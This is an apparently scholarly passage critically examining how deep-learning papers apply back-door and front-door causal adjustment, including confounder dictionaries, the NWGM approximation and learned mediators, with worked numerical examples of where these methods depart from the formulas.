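In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) trained classifiers to predict from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. The confounder C was gender, which they inferred by comparing users' names with census data. They started from 6,000 users, with gender and city evenly balanced, and drew samples in which the two were correlated. They controlled the size of the distribution shift by varying the strength of this correlation between training and test samples while keeping the overall share of each city and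 gender the same.

During training, a logistic regression learns P(y | x, c) from the words x and the user's gender c. The classifier doesn't need the user's gender at test time because it makes one prediction for each gender and averages them, weighted by P(c). Words that mainly indicate gender get much smaller coefficients because the gender feature accounts for the link between gender and city.

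When gender and city correlated strongly in training but only weakly in the test data, adjustment raised the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.79 to 0.85. Adjustment therefore made the classifier more robust, although the adjusted probability is not literally a causal effect here, because the text of a tweet does not cause its author to live in Los Angeles.

Back-door adjustment depends on accurate values of the confounder C. Landeiro and Culotta flipped the recorded gender of a random share of training users, and F1 fell quickly as that share grew. The standard deviation of F1, which they used to measure instability, rose from 0.028 with no errors to 0.062 with 20% errors. They attribute this to attenuation bias. Errors weaken the measured correlation between gender and city, so the model gives the gender feature too little weight and still relies partly on gendered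 words to predict city.

Errors in the recorded values of C can make adjustment much less effective. In the earlier numerical model, the true effect is 0.24 and the raw gap is 0.54. Adjusting for a copy of C with 5% of its values flipped gives an estimate of 0.32. With 20% flipped, the estimate is 0.46, so adjustment removes only about a quarter of the confounding.

In practice, gender would often come from a second classifier, and theirs had an F1 of 0.784. One remedy they tried was to discard users whose predicted gender was uncertain, but a good estimate of the correlation required throwing away about half of the data or more. The other was to estimate the true correlation r from the observed correlation r′,

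r = r′ √(1 + V_e / V_c),

where V_e is the variance of the errors in C and V_c the variance of C itself. They then flipped predicted genders until the correlation in the data matched r. This reduced the standard deviation of F1 from 0.064 to 0.021, and F1 improved by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts. With a much worse gender classifier (F1 of 0.557), the same correction backfired and raised the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.124.

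Adjustment can also lower performance when the confounder's correlation with the label is the same in training and test data. In a second task, predicting whether a Twitter user smoked, the two most robust methods scored about 5 points below plain logistic regression in this setting. Adjustment discards the correlation with gender, which was useful for prediction here.

### Building a substitute

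For photographs, researchers usually construct a stand-in for C. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition*, give a typical recipe. Their task is to recognise what a person in a picture feels, using both the person and the surroundings. Emotions and surroundings are closely linked in the training data. In EMOTIC, one of their datasets, about 40% of the scene types they examined appeared only with anger or only without it. Their module, CCIM, fits between an existing network and its final classifier:

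1. Cover the person in each training picture, so that only the surroundings remain.
2. Pass the result through a network trained to recognise places, which turns it into a vector of 2,048 numbers.
3. Sort these vectors into clusters (256 for EMOTIC) and store the average of each cluster as an entry c_i. Its prior P(c_i) is the share of training pictures in the cluster.
4. For each input, form a weighted average of the entries, and add a linear function of it to a linear function of the input's own feature.

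The stored vectors make up the confounder dictionary. The last step simplifies the back-door adjustment formula. It averages the dictionary entries instead of the predictions, an approximation known as the normalized weighted geometric mean (NWGM), and lets the weights depend on the input as well as on P(c).

Another difference from the gender example seems more serious. In that example, every training user had a known value of c, so the data determined how the prediction should change with c. CCIM does not give the network each picture's cluster. Each picture instead receives a blend of all 256 entries, which the network can use in any way that lowers the training loss. The result has the same form as the back-door formula, but no part of it estimates P(Y | x, c) from pictures with context c. For many scene types no such estimate is possible anyway. If the data contain no angry people in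 a type of scene, for example, positivity fails.

CCIM improved all four networks that Yang and colleagues tried, on all three datasets. On EMOTIC, mean average precision (a ranking score out of 100, averaged over 26 emotions) rose from 27.9 to 30.9 for EMOT-Net, a simple baseline, and from 35.3 to 39.1 for EmotiCon, the strongest of the four. But two emotions, anticipation and sympathy, accounted for about two thirds of EmotiCon's improvement, and its score for suffering fell from 48.1 to 21.5. Yang and colleagues suggest that adjustment overcorrects when an emotion has few examples and little confounding. The test pictures were held-out parts of the same datasets, so they paired scenes and emotions much as the training pictures did. Removing that pairing should help little on such pictures, or even reduce accuracy as it did for the smokers, so the gains are odd evidence that CCIM removes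 confounding.

### What the entries stand for

Other papers fill the dictionary with different things. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is an early example. It introduces VC R-CNN, a network that learns features of objects by using one object in a picture to predict the label of another. The other objects around them serve as C. In a bathroom, a toilet usually comes with a sink, so a network could learn features of toilets that are really features of their surroundings. Each dictionary entry is the average feature of all objects of one class, which gives 80 entries for the photo collection MS-COCO.

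Wang and colleagues first calculated the adjustment from the true object labels, which requires only counting. A person was more likely given do(toilet) than given a toilet, because the adjustment removed the extra weight of sinks, bottles and toothbrushes. They then trained the network and appended its features to those of existing captioning systems. In one system, this raised CIDEr-D, a measure of similarity to human captions, from 122.3 to 130.5. Features from a network that predicted surrounding objects without the dictionary raised it to 127.5, so more than half of the gain did not require adjustment.

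Objects are hard to defend as literal confounders. The dictionary used to predict "sink" contains an entry for sinks, so the outcome is among its own confounders. Wang and colleagues accept that the real confounders include factors such as the type of room, and argue that objects are visible effects of these, so that a toaster and a refrigerator suggest a kitchen. They also say they have not verified the causal role of the entries. Some may be common effects, and adjusting for these would add bias. They discarded training samples that an automatic test flagged to guard against this, but omitting the test barely changed the results.

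*Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (2020) treats what a network learned in pre-training as a confounder when the network has to learn a new class from a few pictures. If most of the lions in those pictures stand on yellow grass, and the pre-trained features represent grass well, the network may come to recognize lions mainly by the grass. More examples reduce this problem, and the paper gives accuracies of 79% with five pictures per class and 95% with 550. Back-door adjustment instead requires dividing the pre-trained knowledge into strata, which the paper acknowledges is not trivial when a third party supplied the network and its training images are unavailable. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) also treats the pre-training data as a confounder, but rejects back-door adjustment because such datasets are often too large to access and stratify.

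CONTA, from *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2020), learns to mark which pixels belong to each object from images whose labels only list the objects. Each entry in its confounder dictionary is the average mask for one class, which roughly describes where in the frame objects of that class tend to be. CONTA computes these averages from its own predicted masks. A classifier produces rough masks, a segmentation model learns from them and predicts better ones, and the averages of the better masks go back into the classifier for the next round. *Knowledge-guided Causal Intervention for Weakly-supervised Object Localization* (2023) reports that CONTA set a new state of the art at the time, but replaces the alternation between two models with a "causal context pool" inside a single model.

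Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chest X-ray Image Classification*, use a network that splits each image's features into a causal part and a confounding part, instead of using a fixed dictionary. The confounding part is meant to capture things like medical devices or letters printed on the film. During training, the network combines the causal part of one image with the confounding part of a randomly chosen image, and learns to predict the diseases in the image that supplied the causal part. Because the true distribution of confounders is hard to obtain, they assume a uniform one. On a collection of 112,120 X-rays, the method reached an average AUC of 0.857, against 0.850 for the best earlier method they list. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Without the causal components the method reached 0.824, but that comparison removes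 both the splitting and the random pairing, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

The method for finding the confounding part has a flaw in principle. One term of the training loss pushes the predictions made from this part towards equal probabilities for all diseases. If that term were perfectly minimised, the confounding part would contain nothing its classifier could use as a shortcut, and mixing it between images would mostly add harmless noise.

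*Causal-LLaVA* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied confounder dictionaries to LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Such models sometimes describe objects that aren't there, such as chairs around a bare table. Hu and colleagues found that the model's average representation of a dining table was close to those of the ten objects that most often appear with one. This clustering was minimal in the output of the frozen image encoder but appeared in the next component, the projector, which is trained to translate image features for the language model.

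They therefore added dictionaries to the projector and to the last layer of the language model. Each entry is the average visual or textual representation of one kind of object, taken from a copy of the model that had trained for a tenth of an epoch. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell slightly, from 33.0% to 30.9% for the smaller of two LLaVA models and from 52.1% to 51.4% for the later LLaVA-1.5. The original LLaVA models with dictionaries also used twice the batch size and half the learning rate of their baselines in pre-training, so the dictionaries may not explain all of the difference.

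### Changing the entries and their weights

If the entries work as confounders, it should matter what they contain and how they are weighted. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested this by altering one part of their method at a time:

| Version | EMOTIC, EMOT-Net | EMOTIC, EmotiCon | Captioning, VC R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | 27.9 | 35.3 | 128.6 |
| Full method | 30.9 | 39.1 | 131.6 |
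| Random entries | 26.6 | 35.1 | 127.5 |
| Entries from an object-recognition network | 28.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Without P(c) | 30.6 | 39.1 | – |
| Weighted by P(c) alone | 30.1 | 38.5 | 128.9 |

(The captioning scores come from a stronger captioning system than the one above, and "no dictionary" there means features learned by predicting surrounding objects.)

Random entries eliminated the gain in every column, so the content of the entries matters. This fits the causal account, but there may be a simpler explanation. CCIM's entries come from a network trained on a large collection of places, and they may just supply knowledge about scenes that the emotion network lacks. The fourth row fits both accounts equally well, since features made for objects describe scenes less well. Distinguishing between them would require entries that are just as informative about scenes but unrelated to the pairing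 of scenes and emotions.

The results for P(c) are harder to reconcile with the causal account. The adjusted probability differs from the ordinary one only in its use of P(c), yet removing P(c) from CCIM, which amounts to assuming that all clusters are equally common, lowered scores by at most 0.3 points on EMOTIC and at most 1.1 points on any of the three datasets. Yang and colleagues take these drops as proof that the prior is indispensable, which seems too strong.

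The last row is the closest to the formula because its weights depend only on how common each entry is. In VC R-CNN, it did hardly better than no dictionary. In CCIM, it kept most of the gain, which is also puzzling because a weighted average with fixed weights is the same vector for every picture, so it carries no information about any of them.

The number of dictionary entries matters less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues tried sizes from 64 to 1,024 and settled on 256 for two datasets and 128 for the third. With real strata, finer divisions would describe the confounder better but leave fewer examples in each stratum, until some combinations had none. A dictionary can grow without this limit because it never divides the training data.

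### Can a cluster centre cause a picture?

The average of a thousand beach scenes is a fixed vector, so the candidate for C must be the variable that records which cluster a picture belongs to. But this variable is computed from the picture, X, which makes it an effect of X, and the back-door criterion excludes effects of X. X also fully determines the cluster, so positivity fails for every picture.

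The cluster can be defended as a proxy for something that did come first, such as the place where the photographer stood. That is reasonable for CCIM, which covers the person and uses a network trained on places. The cluster then measures C with error, so Landeiro and Culotta's experiment applies. Even a moderate error rate can leave most of the confounding in place, and the error rate is unknown without a record of the true scene. Landeiro and Culotta could correct for errors only because they had a separate set of users with known genders.

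The defence is weaker for the other dictionaries. A single object class is a poor measure of a room, and CONTA's masks depend on what the model has already predicted. Nie and colleagues avoid the difficulty with a different graph, in which the image causes both the confounding feature C and the causal feature X. C is then a legitimate adjustment variable because it is not an effect of X. However, their graph also needs an arrow from C to Y, which they justify by treating Y as the classifier's result. The graph therefore describes how a network might go wrong but does not explain where the correlation in the data came from.

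### When an entry contains part of the object

In *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe a problem they call over-adjustment. If every bird photographed against the sky has its wings spread, a stratum labelled "sky" also stands for spread wings. A method that removes whatever distinguishes the sky pictures from the rest will then remove the wings too, although they are good evidence that something is a bird.

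They describe the wings as a mediator Z. With strata that contain only context, adjustment should give

Σ_c Σ_z P(Y | x, z, c) P(z | x) P(c).

If the strata also contain wings, they say, P(z | x) becomes P(z | x, c) and the estimate is wrong. That change does not by itself make the estimate wrong, because summing over z then gives Σ_c P(Y | x, c) P(c), the ordinary back-door formula, which is correct as long as C meets the back-door criterion. The problem is that a stratum defined partly by the wings no longer meets that criterion, because the wings are an effect of X.

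Suppose we replace C in the earlier numerical model with a single variable that equals 1 when C and Z are both 1 (sky and spread wings) and 0 otherwise. Adjusting for this mixed variable gives probabilities of 0.61 and 0.47, a difference of 0.14, while the true effect is 0.24. Adjusting for C and Z as two separate variables would give a difference of zero, since X affects Y only through Z.

CCIM covers the person in each picture before clustering to guard against this. When Yang and colleagues left the person in, the two networks they tested lost between a quarter and three quarters of their gain, depending on the network and dataset. VC R-CNN and Causal-LLaVA have no comparable precaution, because their dictionary entries are averages of the objects themselves.

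### Learning partitions instead of a dictionary

Wang, Zhou and colleagues took another route. Their method, CaaM, divides the training images into splits, each of which stands for one value of the confounder, and looks for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. If a network has to tell birds from bears using only pictures taken on the ground, then the ground is no help. With m splits t and equal weights they write this as

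P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_t P(Y | x, t) P(t), with P(t) = 1/m.

Earlier methods of this kind used human-provided context labels. With these labels, very fine splits break positivity because some combinations, such as fish in the sky, have no images. Accuracy dropped sharply when each context had its own split. Coarser splits avoid these gaps but are more likely to mix context with parts of the object. CaaM is designed to avoid both problems by learning many different partitions, so that a feature such as spread wings doesn't stay tied to the same context in all of them.

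The network computes an attention map, which gives each part of the image's features a weight between 0 and 1. Features multiplied by this weight form the causal branch, and features multiplied by one minus the weight form the confounding branch. Training then alternates between two steps:

- With the partition held fixed, the network learns to classify images from both branches. The causal branch also has to satisfy a penalty taken from invariant risk minimisation, which favours features on which one classifier works well in every split at once.
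- With the network held fixed, the algorithm searches for a new partition that makes the confounding branch violate this penalty as badly as possible.

Only the causal branch makes predictions after training. The method needs no context labels, but it must assume that the confounding features are those whose link to the label varies most across some set of splits.

Unlike most of the work above, CaaM has been tested under distribution shift. The main test used animal pictures from NICO, a dataset that also records contexts such as "on grass" or "in water". For each animal, some contexts were common in training, others were rare, and three out of ten appeared only in the test images. ImageNet-9 is a subset of the ImageNet photo collection with nine broad classes, and the score below averages accuracy over groups of images with similar textures. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that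 fool ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The figures are accuracies in per cent for a small network, ResNet18:

| Method | NICO | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 42.6 | 94.4 | 33.7 |
| With ordinary attention | 42.5 | 94.1 | 34.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, given splits | 41.5 | 94.4 | 33.5 |
| Mixup | 41.5 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| CaaM, given splits | 45.8 | 95.0 | 35.6 |
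| CaaM, learned partitions | 46.6 | 95.8 | 38.6 |

CaaM did best on all three datasets, and it did better with learned partitions than with given ones. Compared with ordinary attention, it helped more on rare contexts than on common ones, as expected if it reduced reliance on context. On ImageNet-9, the share of attention inside the object's bounding box rose from 70% to 78%. The gains were smaller with a small vision transformer than with ResNet18, at 2.0 points on NICO and 1.1 on ImageNet-A.

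In an ablation with random partitions, CaaM's accuracy on NICO fell from 46.6% to 43.4%, only about a point above the network with ordinary attention. Most of the improvement therefore depended on which images were grouped together. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and makes no causal assumptions, came within a point of CaaM on ImageNet-A but did worse than ordinary training on NICO.

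### A dictionary of the model's own embeddings

*CouCE* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a confounder dictionary to image retrieval, where a network turns each image into a vector, or embedding, so that images of the same kind lie close together. Researchers test such networks on classes not seen in training, such as new bird species. Given a photo of a sandpiper, a network that has learned to rely on habitat may retrieve other birds from the same wetland.

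CouCE's dictionary is a queue of the 2,048 most recent embeddings, filtered so that they mainly describe backgrounds. For each image, the method blends the entries that resemble the image's embedding and penalises any overlap between the embedding and the blend. Yuan and colleagues say the blending weights approximate the probability of each background given the image, so CouCE keeps the weighting that back-door adjustment is meant to replace with P(c), the overall probability of each background.

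The filter keeps features that vary a lot within a class and little between classes. This criterion fits incidental backgrounds but not confounding ones. If sandpipers live in wetlands and woodpeckers in forests, habitat features differ strongly between classes, and the filter will tend to exclude them from the dictionary. The X-ray method had the same problem, since it also looked for confounders among features that do not predict the label.

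The dictionary module alone raised the share of queries whose nearest match was correct from 71.1% to 72.3% for birds and from 90.1% to 91.5% for cars. Without the filter, the figure for birds was 71.8%, so about half of that gain came from penalising overlap with unfiltered embeddings. Yuan and colleagues expected backgrounds to matter more for birds than for cars, because bird species are associated with particular habitats. The gain was slightly larger for cars, which suggests that at least part of the module's effect comes from something other than removing backgrounds. Enlarging the dictionary from 2,048 to 8,192 entries made no difference. Yuan and colleagues infer that the entries already cover the range of backgrounds, but the result would be the same if the precise content of the entries mattered little.

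Deep Causal Metric Learning (DCML), a method from 2022, adjusts for the background without a dictionary by reweighting the training images. Images with rarer combinations of class and background get more weight, so that class and background no longer correlate in the weighted data. This is closer to the back-door formula than blending dictionary entries, because it works with combinations that actually occur. However, a few images can have a lot of influence. To balance a pairing of 95% to 5%, as in Waterbirds, each rare image has to count 19 times as much as a common one, which makes the updates to the network erratic.

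Yuan and colleagues argue that the size of this problem depends on the network. DCML was originally tested on an older architecture. When they adapted it to ResNet-50, which usually performs better, it scored about 2% lower than the published results. They attribute the drop to both the reweighting and DCML's attention mechanism, which was designed for the older architecture. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two, and it relies on their own adaptation of a competing method.

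## Moving the average inside the softmax

The back-door formula averages predictions, so a network has to compute P(Y | x, c) for every value of c. If c enters the network at an early layer, this takes one forward pass per value, so with a dictionary of 256 scene clusters, each prediction takes about 256 times as much computation. Yang and colleagues say they approximate the formula in CCIM to avoid this computation, and Wang and colleagues say the same of VC R-CNN. Both use NWGM, which averages first and applies the network's last step once. Liu and colleagues describe NWGM in their survey as a common way to make back-door adjustment efficient.

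### From averaged predictions to averaged scores

The last layer of a classifier gives each class k a score, or logit, s_k(x, c). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(k | x, c) = exp(s_k(x, c)) / Σ_j exp(s_j(x, c)).

Back-door adjustment needs the arithmetic mean of these probabilities over c, which has no simpler form. Their weighted geometric mean does. It multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power P(c), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

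Π_c P(k | x, c)^P(c) = exp(Σ_c P(c) s_k(x, c)) / D(x).

D(x) collects the softmax denominators and is the same for every class. The geometric means add up to less than 1 unless every context gives the same prediction, so we divide each by their sum. D(x) then cancels, which leaves

NWGM_k(x) = exp(s̄_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(s̄_j(x)), with s̄_k(x) = Σ_c P(c) s_k(x, c).

This is the softmax of the mean logits. The derivation is exact up to this point. The approximation is to replace the arithmetic mean in the back-door formula with this normalized geometric mean.

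A second step moves the average further back, from the logits to the features. *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (2020) states that this requires the logits to come from a fully connected layer, which is a linear map. The mean of the logits then equals the logits of the mean feature vector, so the network can compute them from that one vector. If c passes through nonlinear layers first, this step introduces its own error.

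### Dropout and visual attention

The approximation comes from work on dropout, a training method that switches off a random subset of a network's units at every step. Dropout in effect trains a huge number of subnetworks that share weights. Averaging all their predictions at test time is infeasible, so practitioners run the full network once with its weights scaled down. *Understanding Dropout* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2013) explained this practice with three equations, in which the only approximation is replacing the mean with the NWGM. *An empirical analysis of dropout* (2013) tested this replacement and concluded that the geometric mean was a suitable substitute in networks trained with dropout.

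*Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (2021), a paper on locating the part of an image that a phrase describes, credits the step to a 2015 image-captioning paper by Kelvin Xu and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues also cite. Xu's captioning system uses attention, which gives each part of the image a weight for the next word. The system predicts the word once from the weighted average of the parts' features, and NWGM justifies this as an approximation to averaging the predictions made from each part.

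The success with dropout does not necessarily carry over to confounder adjustment. Dropout trains all the subnetworks to give the same answer to the same input, so their logits should be fairly close together. A confounder matters because different values of c lead to different predictions, and the two kinds of mean diverge when the predictions differ.

### How large the error can be

Suppose there are two classes and the second class's logit is fixed at 0, as in the derivation in *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*. The object in the picture adds 1 to the first class's logit, and the context adds either 3 or −3 with equal probability. The first class's logit is then 4 or −2, which gives a probability of 0.98 or 0.12. Back-door adjustment averages these probabilities to get 0.55, whereas NWGM averages the logits to get 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

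The error is larger for the effect of the object. If a different object adds −1 instead of 1, the exact average is 0.45 and NWGM gives 0.27. Swapping the objects therefore changes the true adjusted probability by 0.10, but it changes the NWGM estimate by 0.46.

The size of the error depends mainly on how far the contexts move the logit:

| Contexts add | Exact average | NWGM | Error | Upper bound on error |
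|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ±1 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| ±3 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| ±6 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1.73 |

The bound in the last column follows from Taylor's theorem. The second derivative of the two-class softmax never exceeds about 0.096 in absolute value, so the error is at most half of 0.096, or 0.048, times the variance of the logit across contexts. The bound is tight for weak confounders, but for strong ones it can exceed 1, which makes it useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

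*An empirical analysis of dropout* cites Cartwright and Field's 1978 proof that the gap between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean before normalization is at most the variance of the probabilities divided by twice the smallest of them. In the ±3 example, this bound is 0.78, while the actual gap is 0.21. The bound becomes very loose whenever some context makes the class unlikely, as a strong confounder does.

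NWGM can also change the predicted class. Suppose there are two classes, and the second has a logit of 0. The object adds nothing to the first class's logit, while 70% of contexts add −1 and 30% add 6. The exact average probability of the first class is 0.49, so the classifier should narrowly choose the second. NWGM uses the mean logit, 1.1, which gives the first class a probability of 0.75.

Some published justifications rely on conditions that don't control this error. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* that the approximation holds for many distributions, especially when the confounder has a large number of samples or the averaged function does not vary too much. Only the second condition helps, since ten thousand contexts, half adding 3 and half adding −3, produce the same error as two contexts,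 one adding 3 and the other adding −3.

Yuan and colleagues argue that NWGM is justified in CouCE because their similarity score is approximately linear in the confounder. Linearity justifies moving the average from the logits into the features, but not moving it inside the softmax. In the example above, the logit is exactly linear in what the context adds, and the error is still 0.18. Their argument for linearity is also doubtful. It relies on the blended background vector being a linear combination of dictionary entries, but that doesn't make a function of the vector linear.

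### When the adjustment becomes a bias term

In the worked example the logit was a sum of one part from the object and one from the context. Many modules assume this form, s(x, c) = a(x) + b(c). The mean logit is then

s̄(x) = a(x) + Σ_c P(c) b(c).

The second term contains one number per class and is the same for every input, like the bias in the final layer of an ordinary classifier. Training a network on s̄(x) with the usual log loss is therefore ERM with an extra bias, and it favors background features in a(x) as much as before if they lower the training loss.

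The equations of CERES, a system by Liu, Song and colleagues, show this. CERES receives first-person video and a phrase such as "knife used to cut carrot", and marks the pixels of the object in use. The intended confounder is the tendency of certain objects and actions to occur together. CERES stores an entry for every object–action pair in the training phrases, averages the entries, weighted by frequency, into one fixed vector, and adds this vector to each phrase's representation. Liu, Song and colleagues describe the result as provably back-door adjusted under their assumptions, but they list additivity among the limitations as an approximation.

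A learned bias on the text features could supply the same vector, but adding this module alone raised the overlap between predicted and true regions for objects in use from 59.9% to 61.2%. The gain can't come from removing a correlation between phrases and labels, because ordinary training could already learn the same shift. The fixed vector may have changed how training proceeded, or the gain may be chance, since the researchers found the experiments too demanding to repeat. The module's equivalence to a bias term also fits the earlier finding that VC R-CNN gained hardly anything from entries weighted by P(c) alone.

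Back-door adjustment can still help when the logits are additive. Landeiro and Culotta's tweet classifier had additive logits, and adjustment made it more robust. It received each user's gender during training, so b(c) could absorb the link between gender and city. The benefit would have remained in a(x) even if they had then used NWGM for the predictions. But if a module also replaces b(c) with its average during training, the data provide no way to separate a(x) from b(c).

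### Weights that depend on the input

Most dictionary modules avoid the constant by giving the entries different weights for different inputs. They usually do so with attention, which compares a query vector with each entry and turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. The published equations differ in what supplies the query and in whether P(c) appears at all. (CGR, in the last row, comes from Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Causality is all you need*. It combines blocks for different adjustment formulas to answer questions about images and classify long documents.)

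| Module | What it averages | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| CERES | Object–action entries | P(c) |
| CCIM | Scene clusters | Attention from the input's features, times P(c) |
| VC R-CNN | Object-class entries | Attention from the region to be labelled, times P(c) |
| Causal-LLaVA | Object-class entries | Attention from the input's features or the model's hidden state |
| CGR, back-door block | The input's own features | Attention from the confounder |

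Only the weights in CERES match the back-door formula, which requires the same weights for every input.

In CCIM, the query comes from the combined feature h of the person and the surroundings. The entry c_i gets the weight λ_i(h) P(c_i), where λ_i(h) is the attention. This product has the form of Bayes' rule, by which P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) P(c). If attention is higher for entries that resemble the input, it acts as P(x | c), and the product approximates P(c | x) up to a scale factor. Back-door adjustment is supposed to replace that weighting with P(c). The attention weights are learned, so they need not track resemblance, but nothing in the equations makes them independent of the input.

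The product doesn't give a proper average either, because the attention weights and the frequencies each add up to 1 but their products don't. With 256 equally common clusters, the products add up to 1/256. With unequal clusters, the total changes from picture to picture, depending on whether attention falls on common or rare clusters.

In the earlier example, the object adds 1, and the context adds 3 or −3 equally often. Suppose the attention weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.9 for the context in the picture and 0.1 for the other. The same object then gets a probability of 0.97 in the favourable context and 0.20 in the unfavourable one, although the adjusted probability should be 0.55 in both.

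Hu and colleagues make this choice explicitly in Causal-LLaVA. They identify the conditional weights P(c | h), where h is the model's hidden state, as the source of the bias. But in the appendix, they condition the average over the dictionary on h to keep it from "collapsing to a static vector", and their implementation contains no P(c). Their concern is reasonable, since a static vector would act as a bias term when the logits are additive. However, conditioning on h brings back the weights they set out to remove.

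VC R-CNN has a different problem, which is that its attention query comes from the visual features of Y, the object whose label the network has to predict, instead of from the input object X. The network can therefore pass information about Y straight to the output. In the examples that Wang and colleagues show, the attention mostly goes to plausible context, such as a toaster when X is a sink and Y is a dining table. In their failure cases, it goes to a giraffe when X is a dog and Y is a vase, and to a skateboard when X is a chair and Y is a fork. An irrelevant entry can still help to predict the label, because the layer after the attention can learn to treat "giraffe" as a code for "vase".

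CGR departs furthest from the formula. Its back-door block uses the confounder only as the query and averages the input's own features. Neither the confounder's values nor P(c) enters the average.

Input-dependent weights are correct for a mediator because the front-door formula weights the mediator's values by P(z | x). The same attention layer can therefore be a reasonable approximation for front-door adjustment but the wrong one for back-door adjustment.

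### Exact sums, sampling and interaction

An average with fixed weights can depend on the input if x and c interact, meaning that a feature's effect on the logit differs between contexts. Suppose a word in a tweet raises the logit for New York by 4 if the writer is a man and has no effect if the writer is a woman. If half the writers are men, the word's mean contribution is 2 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. If men write 90% of the tweets that contain the word, weighting by P(c | x) gives 3.6 instead of 2.

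VC R-CNN and CCIM add a linear function of the input to a linear function of the averaged entries, so the input and the confounder can interact only through the attention. Both papers call this reasonable because the input and the confounder both affect the label. That justifies including both terms, but not assuming that their effects are additive.

Interaction alone is not enough, however. An ordinary network can also learn to add 2 for the word. Training on tweets whose writers' gender is known, including some by women who use the word, would lead it to 2 instead of 3.6.

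The exact sum also takes much less computation than the usual argument for NWGM implies. It needs one full forward pass per value of c only if c enters the network early. In these modules c enters near the end, so the network can process the picture once and repeat only the last step for each value. CCIM produces a vector of 128 numbers for a classifier with 26 emotions. If that classifier is a single linear layer, repeating it for all 256 entries takes about 850,000 multiplications per picture, compared with about four billion for one forward pass of ResNet-50, a standard image network. The entries' own contributions are the same for every picture, so the network has to compute them only once per weight update.

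Exact summation removes the NWGM error, and its result doesn't reduce to a bias term even when the logits are additive. But the network is still trained without labels for each image's context, so its predictions for each context need not match P(Y | x, c).

When a confounder has too many values to sum over, the network can draw a few values from P(c) and average the resulting probabilities. In the example with contexts of ±3, one draw has a standard deviation of 0.43. Averaging six draws reduces this to 0.18, about the size of the NWGM error, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.04. NWGM's error stays at 0.18 however much computation is available. During training, the network has to average the sampled probabilities before it takes the logarithm for the loss. Averaging the log losses of the separate draws gives, on average, the negative logarithm of the geometric mean, so the network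 would again be training on a geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean.

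## Whether learned features can serve as the mediator

Front-door adjustment does not need a record of the confounder, but it needs a mediator, and labelled photographs don't come with one. Researchers usually take the mediator from inside the classifier. In *Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) split a network into an early part h and a late part f, and treat the features that pass between them, Z = h(X), as the mediator. They designed this method, CICF, to remove the influence of hidden confounders such as background, brightness and viewpoint. In an appendix, they argue that Z meets the front-door conditions.

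### The graph conditions

Every directed path from X to Y must go through Z. Li and colleagues point out that the network computes its output from Z alone, so Z intercepts every such path. This holds by construction, but only for the network's prediction. In the training data, Y is the label, which an annotator chose by looking at the picture, not at h(X). If h blurs the shape of a bird's bill and the annotator relied on that shape, the picture influences the label along a path that bypasses Z. Changing the activations in that layer would change the prediction but not the label.

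If Y is the prediction, there is no confounding to remove. The condition therefore has to mean that the features match whatever the annotator responded to. No architecture can guarantee this, because it depends on the annotator as well as the model.

Li and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that learned features can serve as the mediator. They tried features from different depths as Z on PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and got the best accuracy from the shallowest ones. They suggest that an early split leaves a larger f, which can learn more. But shallow features mostly describe edges and colours, so they are the least likely to resemble an annotator's judgement. If every layer were a valid mediator, the formula should also give the same answer for all of them.

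The condition that no back-door path is open between X and Z holds. The confounder affects Z only through the picture, so P(z | x, c) = P(z | x), and therefore P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x). Training adapted h to the labels, but the trained h has the same weights for every picture, so the weights cannot create a correlation between X and Z.

Finally, X must block every back-door path from Z to Y, and it does. This condition is meant to let us compare labels across values of Z while X stays fixed. But when Z is a function of X, fixing X also fixes Z, so we cannot make that comparison.

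### Pairs that never occur

Li and colleagues do discuss positivity. They write P(x, z) = P(x) P(z | x) and note that P(z | x) = 1 when z = h(x), so that P(x, h(x)) = P(x) > 0. This is correct, but it only covers each picture paired with its own features. With a deterministic Z, the front-door formula reduces to

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_x′ P(Y | h(x), x′) P(x′).

The sum pairs the features of x with every other picture x′. Such a pair has probability zero unless x′ has the same features as x. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) notes that conditioning on an event of probability zero gives an ill-defined distribution. Most terms of the sum are therefore ill-defined.

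The front-door formula needs every pairing of an image's features with an image, which is about 23 million pairs for the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds. If no two images have identical features, only 4,795 of these pairs (0.02%) occur in the data. Doubling the number of images would double the pairs that occur but quadruple the pairs the formula needs.

A layer that discards information hardly changes this. Suppose h removed the background perfectly, so that a given bird produced the same features against any background. The data would then pair those features with several pictures of that bird, but the formula also needs them paired with pictures of every other bird. For a treatment with two values, Huber requires both treated and untreated cases at every value of the mediator. A deterministic h can meet the corresponding requirement for pictures only if it gives every picture the same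 features, and then Z carries no effect.

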